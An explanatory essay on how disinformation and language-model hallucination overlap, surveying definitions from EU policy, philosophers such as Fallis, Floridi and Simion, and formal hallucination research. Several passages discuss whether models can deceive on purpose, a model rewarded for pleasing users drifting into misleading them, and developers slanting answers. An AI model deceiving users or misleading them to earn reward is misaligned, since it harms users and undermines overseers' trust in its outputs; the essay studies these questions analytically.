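# Disinformation and hallucination in generated text: how the concepts overlap and how to tell them apart

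## The two terms and the three questions behind them

Disinformation is usually defined as false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads in order to mislead. Hallucination is a term from artificial intelligence for a fault in the output of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. It hallucinates when it writes something that its source does not support or, in a later and looser sense, something false.

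The term "disinformation" developed among people who study propaganda and media policy, and "hallucination" developed separately among engineers working on translation and summaries. The terms now overlap because the same models are used to write search answers, news digests and, for some customers, propaganda. A false sentence in such text might be disinformation, a hallucination or both, and it can be hard to tell which.

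### Misinformation and disinformation

The European Commission defines disinformation as false or misleading content "spread with an intention to deceive or secure economic or political gain", and adds that it may cause public harm. It defines misinformation as false or misleading content that people share "without harmful intent", though its effects can still be harmful. The same text can therefore be either, depending on the purpose of whoever passes it on.

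Gain is an alternative to deceit in that wording, so a website that invents stories for advertising income seems to qualify even if its owner does not care whether anyone believes them. Because the definition concerns spreading content, it does not specify who or what wrote it.

Some writers use "misinformation" only for unintentional falsehoods. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, uses it for any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whether the cause is ignorance, accident or deliberate deception, and treats disinformation as the intentional subset. This broader sense is more useful for text of unknown origin, so from here on "misinformation" means false or misleading content, whatever the reason for it.

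Official usage is looser still. The EU's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, a set of commitments signed by platforms, advertisers and fact-checkers, uses "Disinformation" with a capital D to include misinformation, influence operations and foreign interference, so a reader can't infer intent from the word there. The reason may be practical. *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), a report from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a body of fact-checkers and academic researchers, concedes that separating intentional from inadvertent deception can be "challenging, if not impossible, in many cases". Some philosophical accounts leave intent out of the definition.

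### How "hallucination" changed its meaning

Computer scientists first used "hallucination" in a positive sense. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), computer vision researchers used it for techniques that fill in plausible detail, for example to sharpen a low-resolution picture.

In machine translation, "hallucination" became a term for a fault. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to gross failures, in which the translation was "completely untethered from the source material".

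*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applied a finer test to summaries, counting any part of a summary, even a single word, as a hallucination if the document did not support it. Annotators read 500 BBC news articles, each with five one-sentence summaries, four written by software and one by the BBC's own journalists. They found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Human-written summaries could fail this test too. One journalist's summary correctly placed a London mayoral election in 2016, but "2016" counted as a hallucination because the article did not give the year.

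Chatbot users usually supply no source document with a question, so a checker can compare the answer only with real-world facts. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides hallucination into two kinds. Factuality hallucination is disagreement with real-world facts, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. Faithfulness hallucination is a departure from the user's instructions or the material supplied, or a contradiction within the answer. In one of the survey's examples, a user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true, but it counts as a faithfulness hallucination because the user asked for a translation.

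Many researchers now use "hallucination" to mean any plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, without giving it a source to work from, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The older senses are still in use, so specialists can disagree about whether an answer is a hallucination. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that reads a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering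 might not, because it is true. The two researchers are using different reference worlds. A reference world is whatever a definition or test treats as the truth, such as a document, a database or the real world. Liu and colleagues build a formal definition on this idea.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Two further terms distinguish these senses. Faithfulness is agreement between a text and the source it was meant to follow, and factuality is agreement between a text and the world. Maynez and colleagues drew this distinction, and Ji and colleagues adopted it for their survey because other authors had used "fact" to mean whatever the source contained, which made faithfulness and factuality synonyms.

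Unfaithful text comes in two forms, and the survey illustrates both with an article reporting that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary dating the approval to 2021 is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the article. A summary adding that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic hallucination because the article neither supports nor contradicts that claim.

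An extrinsic hallucination can therefore be true, like the journalist's "2016". Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were erroneous, but that result reflects the summaries of the time and does not follow from the definition.

The meaning of "extrinsic" has since changed. Kalai and colleagues use it for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses it in much the same way. If "extrinsic" means "contradicts reality", an extrinsic hallucination cannot be true, and rates measured under the two senses cannot be compared. The discussion below uses the older sense, which, unlike the newer one, separates truth from agreement with a source.

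### Three questions about one news item

We can ask three separate questions about any text: whether it is true, whether it follows its source, and whether anyone meant it to mislead.

Each rewrite has this invented news item as its source: "The council of Harrow Bay voted on Tuesday to close the town library. The building needs a new roof, which would cost 300,000 pounds." We assume that both sentences are true, except where the table notes otherwise.

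| Rewrite | Circumstances | True? | Follows the item? | Meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harrow Bay's library, which needs a 300,000-pound roof, is to close after a council vote." | An editor shortens the item. | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Harrow Bay's council voted seven to four to close the library." | A summarising program adds the count, which happens to be right. | Yes | No | No |
| "Harrow Bay's council has voted to close the library." | A campaigner leaves out the roof so that readers will suspect spite. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
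| "Harrow Bay's library, which needs a 300,000-pound roof, is to close after a council vote." | The reporter had misheard. The roof would cost 30,000 pounds. | No | Yes | No |
| "Harrow Bay's council has voted to keep the library open." | A summarising program makes a slip. | No | No | No |
| "Harrow Bay's council has voted to keep the library open." | A campaigner has a program write it, to keep protesters at home. | No | No | Yes |

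Compared with the editor's plain version, the added vote count changes only the answer about the source, and the campaigner's omission changes only the answer about intent. A rewrite that follows a true item cannot be false, because whatever follows from true sentences is also true. The answer about truth can therefore change on its own only when the item contains a mistake, such as the misheard price, which makes the editor's sentence false with no change in its wording.

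The two versions in which the library stays open matter most for telling disinformation from hallucination. They are the same sentence, which is false and contradicts the item. Taken literally, the source-based definition says that both contain an intrinsic hallucination, but only the campaigner's version is disinformation. Hallucination depends on the answers about truth and source, while disinformation, on the usual definition, depends on intent and on the content being false or misleading, so neither label implies the other or rules it out.

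Real cases can be harder to classify. Shao reports that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which writes short answers above the search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as though it were fact. The claim was false, but it repeated what its source said, and Google did not intend to mislead anyone. Arguably, a reading that misses the joke is not faithful to the source, but that depends on whether the source's tone counts as part of its content. For a chatbot's answer with no document behind it, like the three wrong birthdays, the question about the source may have no answer.

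### Whose intent?

The question "Did anyone mean it to mislead?" leaves open who "anyone" is. A forged letter usually has one obvious suspect, but generated text has at least four candidates, and their intentions may differ.

When someone asks a model for a false story, the request is good evidence that the falsehood in the text is not accidental. It is weaker evidence that the person intends to mislead, because a novelist may want a fake newspaper report for a chapter, and a researcher may want a thousand of them to train a detector.

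The person who publishes the text may have a different purpose from the person who prompted it. Suppose a clerk asks for an honest summary of the Harrow Bay item and the program introduces an error. The owner of a local website notices the error but publishes the summary anyway because the error suits a friend on the council. The hallucination is now also disinformation. The Commission's definition focuses on this stage, since it is about spreading.

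The developer, meaning the company or group that trains the model and sets its standing instructions, could build a system to slant its answers. Developers also cause falsehoods unintentionally. Shao orders inaccuracies by how much human agency goes into them, with a middle group between deliberate deception and hallucination. This group contains false output caused by well-intentioned guardrails, the restrictions developers add for safety.

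Language models also produce plenty of false text that nobody asked for, and the usual explanation involves no motive. A model trained to predict the next word has no pattern for working out facts that appear rarely or never in its data, such as a stranger's birthday, so it tends to fill the gap with something plausible, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Most of the tests developers use to choose between models then reward guessing, because they give credit for a right answer and none for "I don't know".

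Researchers disagree about whether a model could ever do more than this and mislead on purpose. Shao holds that AI systems have neither intent nor any awareness of what is true. Other researchers refer to models' "intentional and unintentional deception", as in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025). Some experimental evidence supports them. Deceiving someone on purpose requires understanding that they can hold a false belief, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Hagendorff of whether models can reason in this way. In one scenario, a burglar asks where an expensive object is. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to the wrong room, while an older GPT-3 model failed even at simple scenarios of this kind. The result shows that a model can work out how a deception would go, but because the question was about a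 character in a story, it does not show that the model was deceiving the person who set it.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) sets a stricter condition. An agent deceives only if it misleads another while privately keeping an accurate picture of the situation, and experimenters who cannot establish both should be wary of using the word. It is hard to establish that a model has such a picture. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats attributing beliefs to a model as an "intentional stance", a way of describing a system that is justified if it helps predict what the system will do. The stance is often useful, but a change in the prompt easily alters what a model appears to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. Attributing beliefs to them can therefore be harder than attributing beliefs to people or animals.

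Part of the question can be asked without settling what intent is. When a model made a statement, was there evidence, from its other answers or its internal workings, that it represented the statement as false? If so, the statement is a knowing falsehood. The wrong birthdays show no sign of this. The model gave a different date on each of three attempts, so it seems to have been guessing rather than withholding the right date.

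## Does disinformation require an intent to mislead?

The wrong birthdays were easy to believe, but nobody meant them to mislead, so they aren't disinformation on the usual definition. Several philosophers reject that definition because they think disinformation requires a different intention or none at all. On some of their accounts, an ordinary hallucination is disinformation.

Philosophers rely on conceptual analysis here because no experiment can settle the question. They propose conditions for a term and then look for counterexamples. A definition is too broad if it includes something that competent speakers would not call disinformation, and too narrow if it excludes something that they would. Fallis (2015) tests each of the main candidate definitions this way in *What Is Disinformation?*.

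Fallis starts from three features of disinformation that he expects most people to accept. First, it is information, in the loose sense that it represents the world as being a certain way, accurately or not. Second, it is misleading, meaning that it is likely to create false beliefs, though it doesn't always do so. Third, it is no accident that it misleads. Honest mistakes can have the first two features, so the argument is mostly about what, besides an intention to mislead, could make it no accident that content misleads.

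### Four definitions and the cases against them

The philosopher Luciano Floridi gave the earliest definition in 1996, writing that disinformation arises "whenever the process of information is defective". Fallis judges this too broad because it would include honest mistakes. In November 1948, for example, the *Chicago Tribune* ran the headline "Dewey Defeats Truman" about a presidential election that Truman had won. The process was clearly defective, and many readers in Chicago probably believed the headline, but the newspaper did not intend to mislead them. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023) point out in *Fake News!* that Floridi's own examples, such as propaganda and censorship, suggest a purpose behind the defect, although his wording does not require one. A hallucination is surely a defect in the process, so it is disinformation under Floridi's definition.

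In 2005 Floridi added the condition that the source must know the content is false. The *Tribune*'s editors did not know, so their headline no longer counts as disinformation. But jokes and sarcastic remarks would count, because speakers know they are false, even though they expect their audience to know it too. Road maps would also count, because mapmakers knowingly draw roads wider than scale to make them visible. So would a story in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, about Al Gore putting his infant son in a rocket to escape a dying planet. Likewise, if a language model tells a joke and represents it as false, the joke meets Floridi's condition, but that does not make it disinformation.

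In 2004, the philosopher James Fetzer compared disinformation to lying. He defined it as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends to mislead with, which rules out jokes. Fallis objects that a liar can get the facts wrong. Suppose the police ask where your friend is hiding. You believe he is with his cousins outside the city, so you say he is in the cemetery. However, he has gone there without telling you. You have lied, but your statement is true and does not mislead the police. Fetzer's definition is also too narrow, because it covers only statements and leaves out doctored photographs. During the 2004 presidential campaign, people circulated a photograph of John Kerry and Jane Fonda together at an anti-war rally, which someone had made by joining two separate pictures.

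Floridi's 2011 definition handles both problems. It covers false content, including images, that someone conveys in order to mislead, which is close to the usual definition and to dictionary definitions. Fallis has a minor objection about lies that nobody would believe, such as a child's post on Paul Krugman's blog saying that Krugman has cooties. His larger objections are that disinformation can be true and that its source may not want to mislead anyone.

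### True, side-effect and adaptive disinformation

True content can mislead. When pursuers who did not recognise Saint Athanasius asked him where the traitor Athanasius was, he replied, "Not far away," which was true and misled them as he intended. A television commercial once showed Black Flag Roach Killer beating a rival brand, and nothing on screen was false, but the makers had used roaches bred to resist the rival's poison. Søe (2018), in *Algorithmic detection of misinformation and disinformation*, similarly concludes that misinformation and disinformation differ from ordinary information mainly in that they mislead, and that true content can mislead with or without intent.

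Fallis's next case is a website that advertised a town in Minnesota as a tropical paradise. Its makers wanted to teach people to recognise bad information online. Other researchers have put errors into Wikipedia to see how long they would last. None of these people wanted anyone to believe the falsehoods, but they needed content that could mislead, because they or their students would have learned nothing from an obvious fake. Fallis calls such content "side-effect disinformation". A researcher who has a model write fake news to train a detector, and then publishes the articles, seems to be doing much the same thing.

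In 2009 Fallis had proposed a definition that covers such cases, under which disinformation is misleading information that its source intends to mislead people, or at least foresees will mislead them. *The Onion* is a problem for this definition too, because its editors know that some people take its stories seriously. Iran's state-run news agency once reported as real an invented *Onion* poll in which most rural white voters preferred President Ahmadinejad's company to Obama's. The editors foresee such errors but don't intend them, so Fallis drops the part about foresight.

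That change matters more for chatbots than it did for satire. Developers know that their models invent things, and Shao mentions their small notices warning that AI may make mistakes. Developers cannot foresee which answers will mislead someone, just as *The Onion*'s editors cannot foresee which stories will. One can therefore fairly argue that every ordinary hallucination is disinformation on the 2009 definition.

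Fallis also has to account for sources that neither intend nor foresee that they will mislead anyone. Many animals give alarm calls when no predator is around, roughly 10 to 15% of the time. The others run off and leave food behind, which the caller eats. A squirrel probably does not understand that other squirrels have beliefs, so it cannot intend to give them false ones, but the food reinforces the behaviour. People who sincerely believe conspiracy theories can spread them in a similar way. Certain websites attract readers by promoting claims that those readers find convincing, and this keeps the claims in circulation. Fallis calls both cases adaptive disinformation.

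Defining disinformation by its benefit to the sender instead would cover the squirrel but leave out some lies. The philosopher Brian Skyrms describes deceptive signals as misinformation that a sender produces systematically and that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. This leaves out the friend who says "You look great!" to be kind, since the lie doesn't harm the listener. Even without the requirement of harm, it leaves out patients who lie to their doctors about what they eat, because those patients may only harm themselves.

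### Content with the function of misleading

Intention explains some of these cases and benefit explains the others. Fallis covers both by defining disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading someone. Things acquire functions in at least two ways. A chair is for sitting on because someone designed it for that, and a heart is for pumping blood because it evolved to do that. A lie gets its function in the first way, from the liar's intention to mislead. The conspiracy theorist's claims get theirs in the second way, because someone systematically benefits when people believe them.

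On this account, whether a text is disinformation depends on its history. A perfect copy of *The Starry Night* would not be a Van Gogh, because Van Gogh did not paint it. Similarly, one of two identical texts can be disinformation while the other is not, as with the two reports that Harrow Bay's library would stay open.

Something can also acquire a function after it is made. A stapler becomes a doorstop when someone starts using it as one, and an *Onion* story would become disinformation if the editors began to defend it in earnest. Staying silent can have the same effect. Fallis thinks that people's false belief is no longer an accident if the source notices it and could correct it but does not.

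Nobody designs an ordinary hallucination to mislead, so it could have that function only if misleading people brought some benefit. The tests Kalai and colleagues describe reinforce confident guessing, but a guess earns credit only when it is right, so the reward does not depend on misleading anyone. Fallis makes a similar distinction about *The Onion*, which attracts readers because its false stories are funny, not because people believe them.

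The answer could depend on how the model was trained. If a developer rewarded a model for pleasing its users, and users liked confident answers they could not check, misleading people would help to earn the reward. The model's errors would then look much more like adaptive disinformation. Some researchers define deception by AI systems in similar functional terms. The answer could also change if the developer learned that its chatbot kept repeating a particular falsehood and did nothing about it.

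Floridi does not think such refinements are worth the effort. Someone buying steel rails to join two cities needs to know the distance to the nearest metre, he says, and Fallis is concerned with centimetres. Fallis replies that his cases are common and can be dangerous. People tend to trust photographs more than testimony, for instance, and an intention to mislead is harder to prove when nothing the deceiver said was false.

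A more serious worry is that the account may really be two definitions. Fallis admits that designed and evolved functions are difficult to unify, and that the analysis may turn out to be "intention or benefit" after all. Weatherall and O'Connor raise a different concern about parents who share false claims about vaccines with other parents. The parents are sincere and want to help, but claims shared this way may be especially good at misleading people. If that is enough to give the claims a misleading function, the account blurs the line between disinformation and sincere error. It may not be enough, since, as Weatherall and O'Connor note, the parents do not obviously gain anything.

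### Simion's account: ignorance without a purpose

Content can also do harm without making anyone believe something false. Before D-Day the Allies sent fake radio transmissions suggesting that the invasion would come at Calais. Fallis imagines that the Germans were too suspicious to believe anything they intercepted, but that the transmissions might still have kept them from working out that the real target was Normandy. He allows that one might widen his definition to include this case. In 2023 the philosopher Mona Simion proposed a new account of disinformation, which centres on the loss of knowledge and requires neither intention nor function.

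For Simion, disinformation is content with a disposition to generate or increase ignorance in normal conditions. Ignorance includes false belief, but also doubt in someone who used to know. Rambod, Samadi and Eslami, in *Disinformation as weaponised ignorance*, give the formal version. Let *p* be a true proposition and *r* a message. The message is disinformation about *p* for a given audience if:

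Pr(*p* given *r*) < Pr(*p*)

This means the message makes the truth less probable. The probability is evidential. It measures how strongly the evidence available to the audience supports *p*, which may differ from how confident the audience feels.

In an invented example, a resident of Harrow Bay hears from two councillors that the library will close, and on that evidence the closure is 90% probable. A news digest then reports that the library will stay open, and the probability falls to 40%. The library is in fact closing, so the report is disinformation for this resident because it lowered the probability of something true, regardless of who wrote it or why.

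Simion's main example is a black-box AI, a system whose inner workings people cannot follow, that learns to systematically spread false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Its designers did not intend this, and neither the system nor any person benefits, so the claims have no misleading function of either kind. Simion still thinks they are disinformation. Her second example is a trusted, well-meaning local journalist who is too easily impressed by scientific disagreement. The journalist reports that scientists disagree about climate change and the safety of vaccines. This is true, because a few isolated scientists do dissent, but viewers become reluctant to believe the experts.

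Simion and Kelp (2026), in *On Conceptual Disinformation*, repeat that disinformation requires neither an intention nor a function to mislead, and they describe a kind that damages people's grasp of concepts. A plausible example is a campaign that teaches people to call something a vaccine only if it gives complete protection. Abath (2025), in *What's Going On?*, builds on Simion's account to argue that people who understand how something works are harder to disinform about it.

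Simion's condition applies to a single hallucination as well as to a machine that campaigns against vaccines. It also applies to the headline "Dewey Defeats Truman". On the morning after the election, the headline made it less probable, on the evidence that Chicago readers had, that Truman had won. Fallis rejected Floridi's first definition because of this headline, on the grounds that honest mistakes are not disinformation. Simion holds that people can disinform blamelessly, just as they can do other bad things blamelessly, and would presumably say that the *Tribune* did so. Much of the disagreement is about whether Simion seems to have discovered something about disinformation or to be describing something else.

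### Does the ignorance account take in too much?

Ausili (2025), in *The inseparable link between disinformation and attitudes*, argues that disinformation does require an intent to mislead, and objects that Simion tries to define it without considering the intentions of those who create and spread it. Rambod and colleagues support the same objection with studies of parents who were sceptical about the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine. After receiving accurate information about the vaccine's safety, some parents became more convinced that vaccines cause autism. Rambod and colleagues say that this accurate information would count as disinformation on Simion's account.

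This example is weaker than it looks. Harris (2023), in *Beyond Belief*, notes that people often overstate this "backfire effect", and that accurate information has corrected false beliefs in many studies, at least temporarily. The objection also seems to confuse evidence with confidence. A parent who reads sound research and becomes surer that vaccines cause autism has better evidence than before but has responded badly to it. The evidential probability that vaccines do not cause autism has gone up, so the research does not meet Simion's condition.

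Simion considers a simpler and more damaging example. Someone tells you, truthfully, that it is raining. You know that Mary dislikes rain, so it is now less probable, on your evidence, that she is out for a walk, but she is. A true and innocent remark has made a truth less probable, without any bad reasoning on your part. Simion replies that accusing the speaker of disinformation would be strictly correct but inappropriate, because Mary's walk was not under discussion. This explains why the accusation sounds odd, but it also means accepting that a great many true statements are disinformation about something.

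Rambod and colleagues have a more practical worry about advice that becomes outdated. Early in an epidemic, experts may give careful advice based on limited evidence. Once better data arrive, that advice misleads anyone who finds it without its context. On Simion's account, it then seems to be disinformation, even if nobody has reposted it for a bad purpose. The account's verdicts can also differ between audiences with slightly different backgrounds. Fallis's account partly shares this second problem, since a forged letter that fools Dr Watson may not fool Sherlock Holmes. He suggests asking what would mislead a reasonable person.

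### Two attempts to keep a purpose

Harris agrees with Simion that disinformation need not aim at false belief, but still thinks it requires an intention. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 came down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Russian outlets published several incompatible explanations, including an attack by Ukrainian jets and a NATO attempt on Putin's plane. Harris thinks the aim was to confuse the public, since anyone trying to make people believe one of these stories would have done better not to publish the others.

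According to Harris, disinformation can also bypass belief. Some visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon sincerely believe that it is safe but still cannot bring themselves to step onto it. Similarly, videos of people shaking uncontrollably after a vaccination can make viewers hesitate even if they see no rational basis for it. Harris therefore defines disinformation as content that someone intends to use to manipulate an audience's behaviour. It works by producing beliefs or gut-level associations that the audience should not have, or by preventing ones that it should have. The word "should" is the weak point, because Harris has no settled account of what makes an association wrong, though it is fairly clear what makes a belief wrong.

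Harris does not see why the black-box AI's claims should count as disinformation rather than just misinformation or fake news, but allows that the disagreement may be a matter of intuition. Harris judges a bot network's output by the intentions of whoever created the network, so if they did not mean to manipulate anyone, the output is not disinformation.

Rambod and colleagues combine Simion's account with Fallis's. On their view, disinformation must have a disposition to generate ignorance, and that disposition must be part of a misleading function. Content that meets only the first condition is "contextually harmful misinformation". They use "epistemic pollution" as a broader term for whatever degrades the information environment, and they place chatbot output in this category as long as no human campaign is behind it. If someone builds a chatbot into a campaign that exploits people's ignorance,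 the result is disinformation.

It is not clear how much the combination adds. Rambod and colleagues compare their verdicts with Fallis's on seven kinds of case, and the only difference is that they specify how to classify bullshit that no one has put to a misleading use. The function test decides nearly all the cases. They also say that "foreseen intent" can supply the function, but they don't explain the phrase. If foreseeing that people will be misled is enough, then *The Onion* counts as disinformation again, and chatbots probably do too.

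Another solution is to define disinformation as an activity rather than a kind of content. *Information hazards as activity and content* does this, and allows misinformation to be either. This definition works well when a liar passes a text to someone who believes it, since only the liar is then engaged in disinformation.

Weatherall and O'Connor doubt that the exact boundary is worth arguing over, partly because a false claim does the same harm whatever its author intended. That is a good reason not to measure harm by intent, but it is less persuasive when the question is how a falsehood came about, because the remedy depends on the cause. A lie calls for finding the liar, while a hallucination calls for repairing or checking the system. Fallis says that the signs of lying are also unlikely to be the same as the signs of not knowing the subject. Loose definitions cause practical problems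 too. Søe looked at four projects on automatically detecting or tracking false content online and found four definitions of misinformation and three of disinformation, so the same post could get different labels from different projects.

### Bullshit, or indifference to the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for a kind of speech that is neither honest nor a lie. A liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter does not care what the truth is. For example, a student who has not done the reading may talk in class anyway and say some true things, but only to sound well prepared. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes Frankfurt's explanation that the bullshitter may not deceive us about the facts, or even intend to, but necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", meaning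 what he is up to.

In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model is trying to perceive the world and failing. In their view, the model is designed to produce text that looks like human writing rather than to represent the world. It produces true sentences in the same way as false ones.

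Humphries distinguishes two kinds of bullshit in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*. Soft bullshit is anything a speaker produces without regard for the truth. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing. The three philosophers are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit. They are more tentative about hard bullshit, which would require the program to have intentions, though it might have them because of how its makers designed it.

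Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts part of this argument. A model can bullshit, because it can answer a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but it need not do so if it has appropriate guardrails. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, rejects the argument, saying it has implausible implications, and uses philosophical theories of function to give a different account of what language models are. Routledge also considers the rhetoric counterproductive in education, where teachers and students need to learn how to use these tools well.

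The tests that reward guessing give some support to both sides. Models score higher on these tests when they answer correctly, so truth helps to shape them, and calling them simply indifferent to it is an exaggeration. But a student who fills in something plausible because a blank earns no marks is bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, and a model trained to do well on such tests is in a similar position. How indifferent a particular model is to the truth is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tried to measure it.

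Even if it is fair to call a model's output "bullshit", the word cannot replace "hallucination", because it applies to true answers as well as false ones. It also does not settle whether the false answers are disinformation. The website owner who invents stories for advertising income is a bullshitter, and the stories seem to be disinformation under the European Commission's definition. Rambod and colleagues classify bullshit as disinformation when someone puts it to a misleading use and as pollution otherwise.

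### Hallucination as a distinct kind of inaccuracy

Shao wants a separate category for hallucinations. Researchers usually attribute human misinformation to biased thinking, motivated reasoning or an attempt to deceive. Shao argues that none of these explanations fits a program without beliefs or goals, and looks for the causes of hallucinations in how people build and use the program.

*New sources of inaccuracy?* compares these causes to holes in slices of Swiss cheese, which let an error through when they line up. The first slice is the training data, which may be biased or incomplete. The second is the training process, which is so opaque that outputs are hard to trace back to their causes. The third is the checking afterwards, which often misses subtle errors such as fake citations. Vague or contradictory prompts from users also make hallucinations more likely. Shao concludes that familiar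 remedies such as fact-checking and reminders to think about accuracy will not be enough, since they often assume that someone is deliberately communicating.

Shao describes hallucination inconsistently, calling it "a distinct form of misinformation" at the start of the article and "different from misinformation" at the end. Only the first description fits Shao's broad definition of misinformation.

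A lack of intent to mislead would not be enough to set hallucinations apart, because honest human mistakes lack it too. Belief distinguishes them better. The *Tribune*'s editors believed that Dewey had won, while someone who printed the headline as a lie would have believed that he had lost. If Shao is right about language models, a hallucination involves neither belief, so it is neither an honest mistake nor a lie. If a model knowingly produced a falsehood, this description would not fit.

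### What each account makes of an invented citation

A student asks a chatbot in good faith for research on sleep and memory. It recommends an article that does not exist, with an author, journal and year, and the student believes it. Errors like this can be rare. Shao mentions a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were invented, on scientific topics with a broad consensus. The developer has tried to prevent such errors and gains nothing when people believe them, and there is no evidence that the model internally represented the citation as false.

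The verdicts in the table depend on these assumptions. If the student learned that the article did not exist and cited it anyway to get a better mark, the citation would become disinformation on every account that requires an intention or a function.

| Account | Is the citation disinformation? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi (1996): the process of information is defective | Yes | The process went wrong. An honest mistake by a librarian would count too. |
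| Fetzer (2004): a statement on a par with a lie | No | Nobody made the statement believing it false and intending to mislead. |
| Floridi (2005): a falsehood that its source knows to be false | No | The developer did not know about it, and there is no evidence that the model represented it as false. |
| Fallis's 2009 definition: misleading content whose source intends or foresees this | Arguably yes | The developer foresees that some answers will mislead people, though not which ones. |
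| Floridi (2011): a falsehood that someone conveys in order to mislead | No | Nobody had that purpose. |
| Fallis's 2015 definition: misleading content with the function of misleading | No | Nobody designed it to mislead, and nobody benefits when it does. |
| Simion (2023), and Simion and Kelp: content disposed to generate ignorance | Yes | On the student's evidence, it is now less probable that no such article exists, which is the truth. |
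| Harris: content that someone intends to use to manipulate behaviour | No | Nobody was trying to manipulate the student. |
| Rambod and colleagues: ignorance and a misleading function together | No | It can generate ignorance but has no misleading function, so it is "epistemic pollution". |
| Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024): bullshit | No verdict | They would call it soft bullshit at least, which may or may not be disinformation. |
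| Shao: hallucination as a distinct kind of inaccuracy | No | Disinformation is intentional, and the citation came from a system without intent. |

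## Texts that follow their source but mislead, and texts that depart from it but are true

The invented citation had no source document, so a checker could only compare it with the world. A checker can also compare a summary or a rewritten news story with its source, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. Readers rely on a summary to learn both what is true and what the source contains. A program that accurately repeats a false article misinforms them about the world. If it adds a true detail that the article lacks, it misinforms them about the article's contents.

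A *faithful fake* is a text that agrees with its source but misleads, and an *unfaithful truth* is a text that is true but unsupported by its source. People disagree about whether either is a hallucination, and a formal definition helps explain why.

### Hallucination relative to a reference world

Liu and colleagues define hallucination so that anyone using the term has to state what they are comparing the text with. They start with a reference world, *W*, which consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible histories (such as the instructions and conversation so far) and rules about which states and histories can occur together.

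The view, *V*, is the part of the reference world, *W*, that the model has access to when it receives an input *x*. A model summarising an article usually has access to all of *W*. A chatbot answering from memory has access to none of it, although *W* still determines whether the answer is right.

The conflict policy, *P*, determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. For a summary, the article might override general knowledge. Given all this, the truth function, *T*, labels a claim *c* as true, false or unknown.

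To apply the definition, a checker splits the model's output *y* into its separate claims, *C*(*y*). The output contains a hallucination if and only if:

*T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c* in *C*(*y*)

In one of the paper's examples, an article reports that a company called TechCorp had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, less than the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, and that its chief executive blamed supply problems. A model's summary gives the revenue correctly but adds that TechCorp exceeded expectations and that the chief executive praised its strong performance. The reference world is the facts in the article, the model can see the whole article, and no outside knowledge may override it. The claim about revenue is true and the other two are false, and either false claim alone would make the summary a hallucination.

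The same procedure shows why the two researchers disagreed about the model's reply that Sherlock Holmes is fictional and has no real address.

| | The passage is the reference world | The real world is the reference world |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict policy | The passage overrides outside knowledge | Real-world facts override the passage |
| "Holmes is a fictional character" | Unknown, because the passage does not mention it | True |
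| "Holmes has no real address" | False | True |
| Is the reply a hallucination? | Yes | No |

If the model had given the address in the passage, 221B Baker Street, both verdicts would have been reversed. The researchers therefore need to agree on what the question was about, rather than look more closely at the reply.

That is easy in an artificial setting such as chess, where a program can check any claim about the board. It is harder for open questions, because nobody has a complete description of the real world. Liu and colleagues suggest using a limited substitute, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a particular day. Checkers also have to decide how to split a text into claims, because the definition doesn't specify this.

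### Lies and unknown claims

The formula leaves out why a model wrote what it did, so the campaigner's false report about Harrow Bay's library counts as a hallucination, as does the summarising program's.

Cossio presents another formal definition that is also based on outputs rather than the reasons for them, though it describes a model rather than a text. In this definition, a function *f* gives the one correct output for every input. A model *h* hallucinates if, at every stage *i* of its training, there is some input *s* for which *h*ᵢ(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*).

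In their prose, Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" more narrowly, for errors that come from a mistaken internal picture of the world. They exclude errors of incentive, in which a model "may know it is uncertain" but answers confidently because of its training or its prompt. This exclusion also seems to cover knowing falsehoods and false text that a model wrote because its prompt asked for it.

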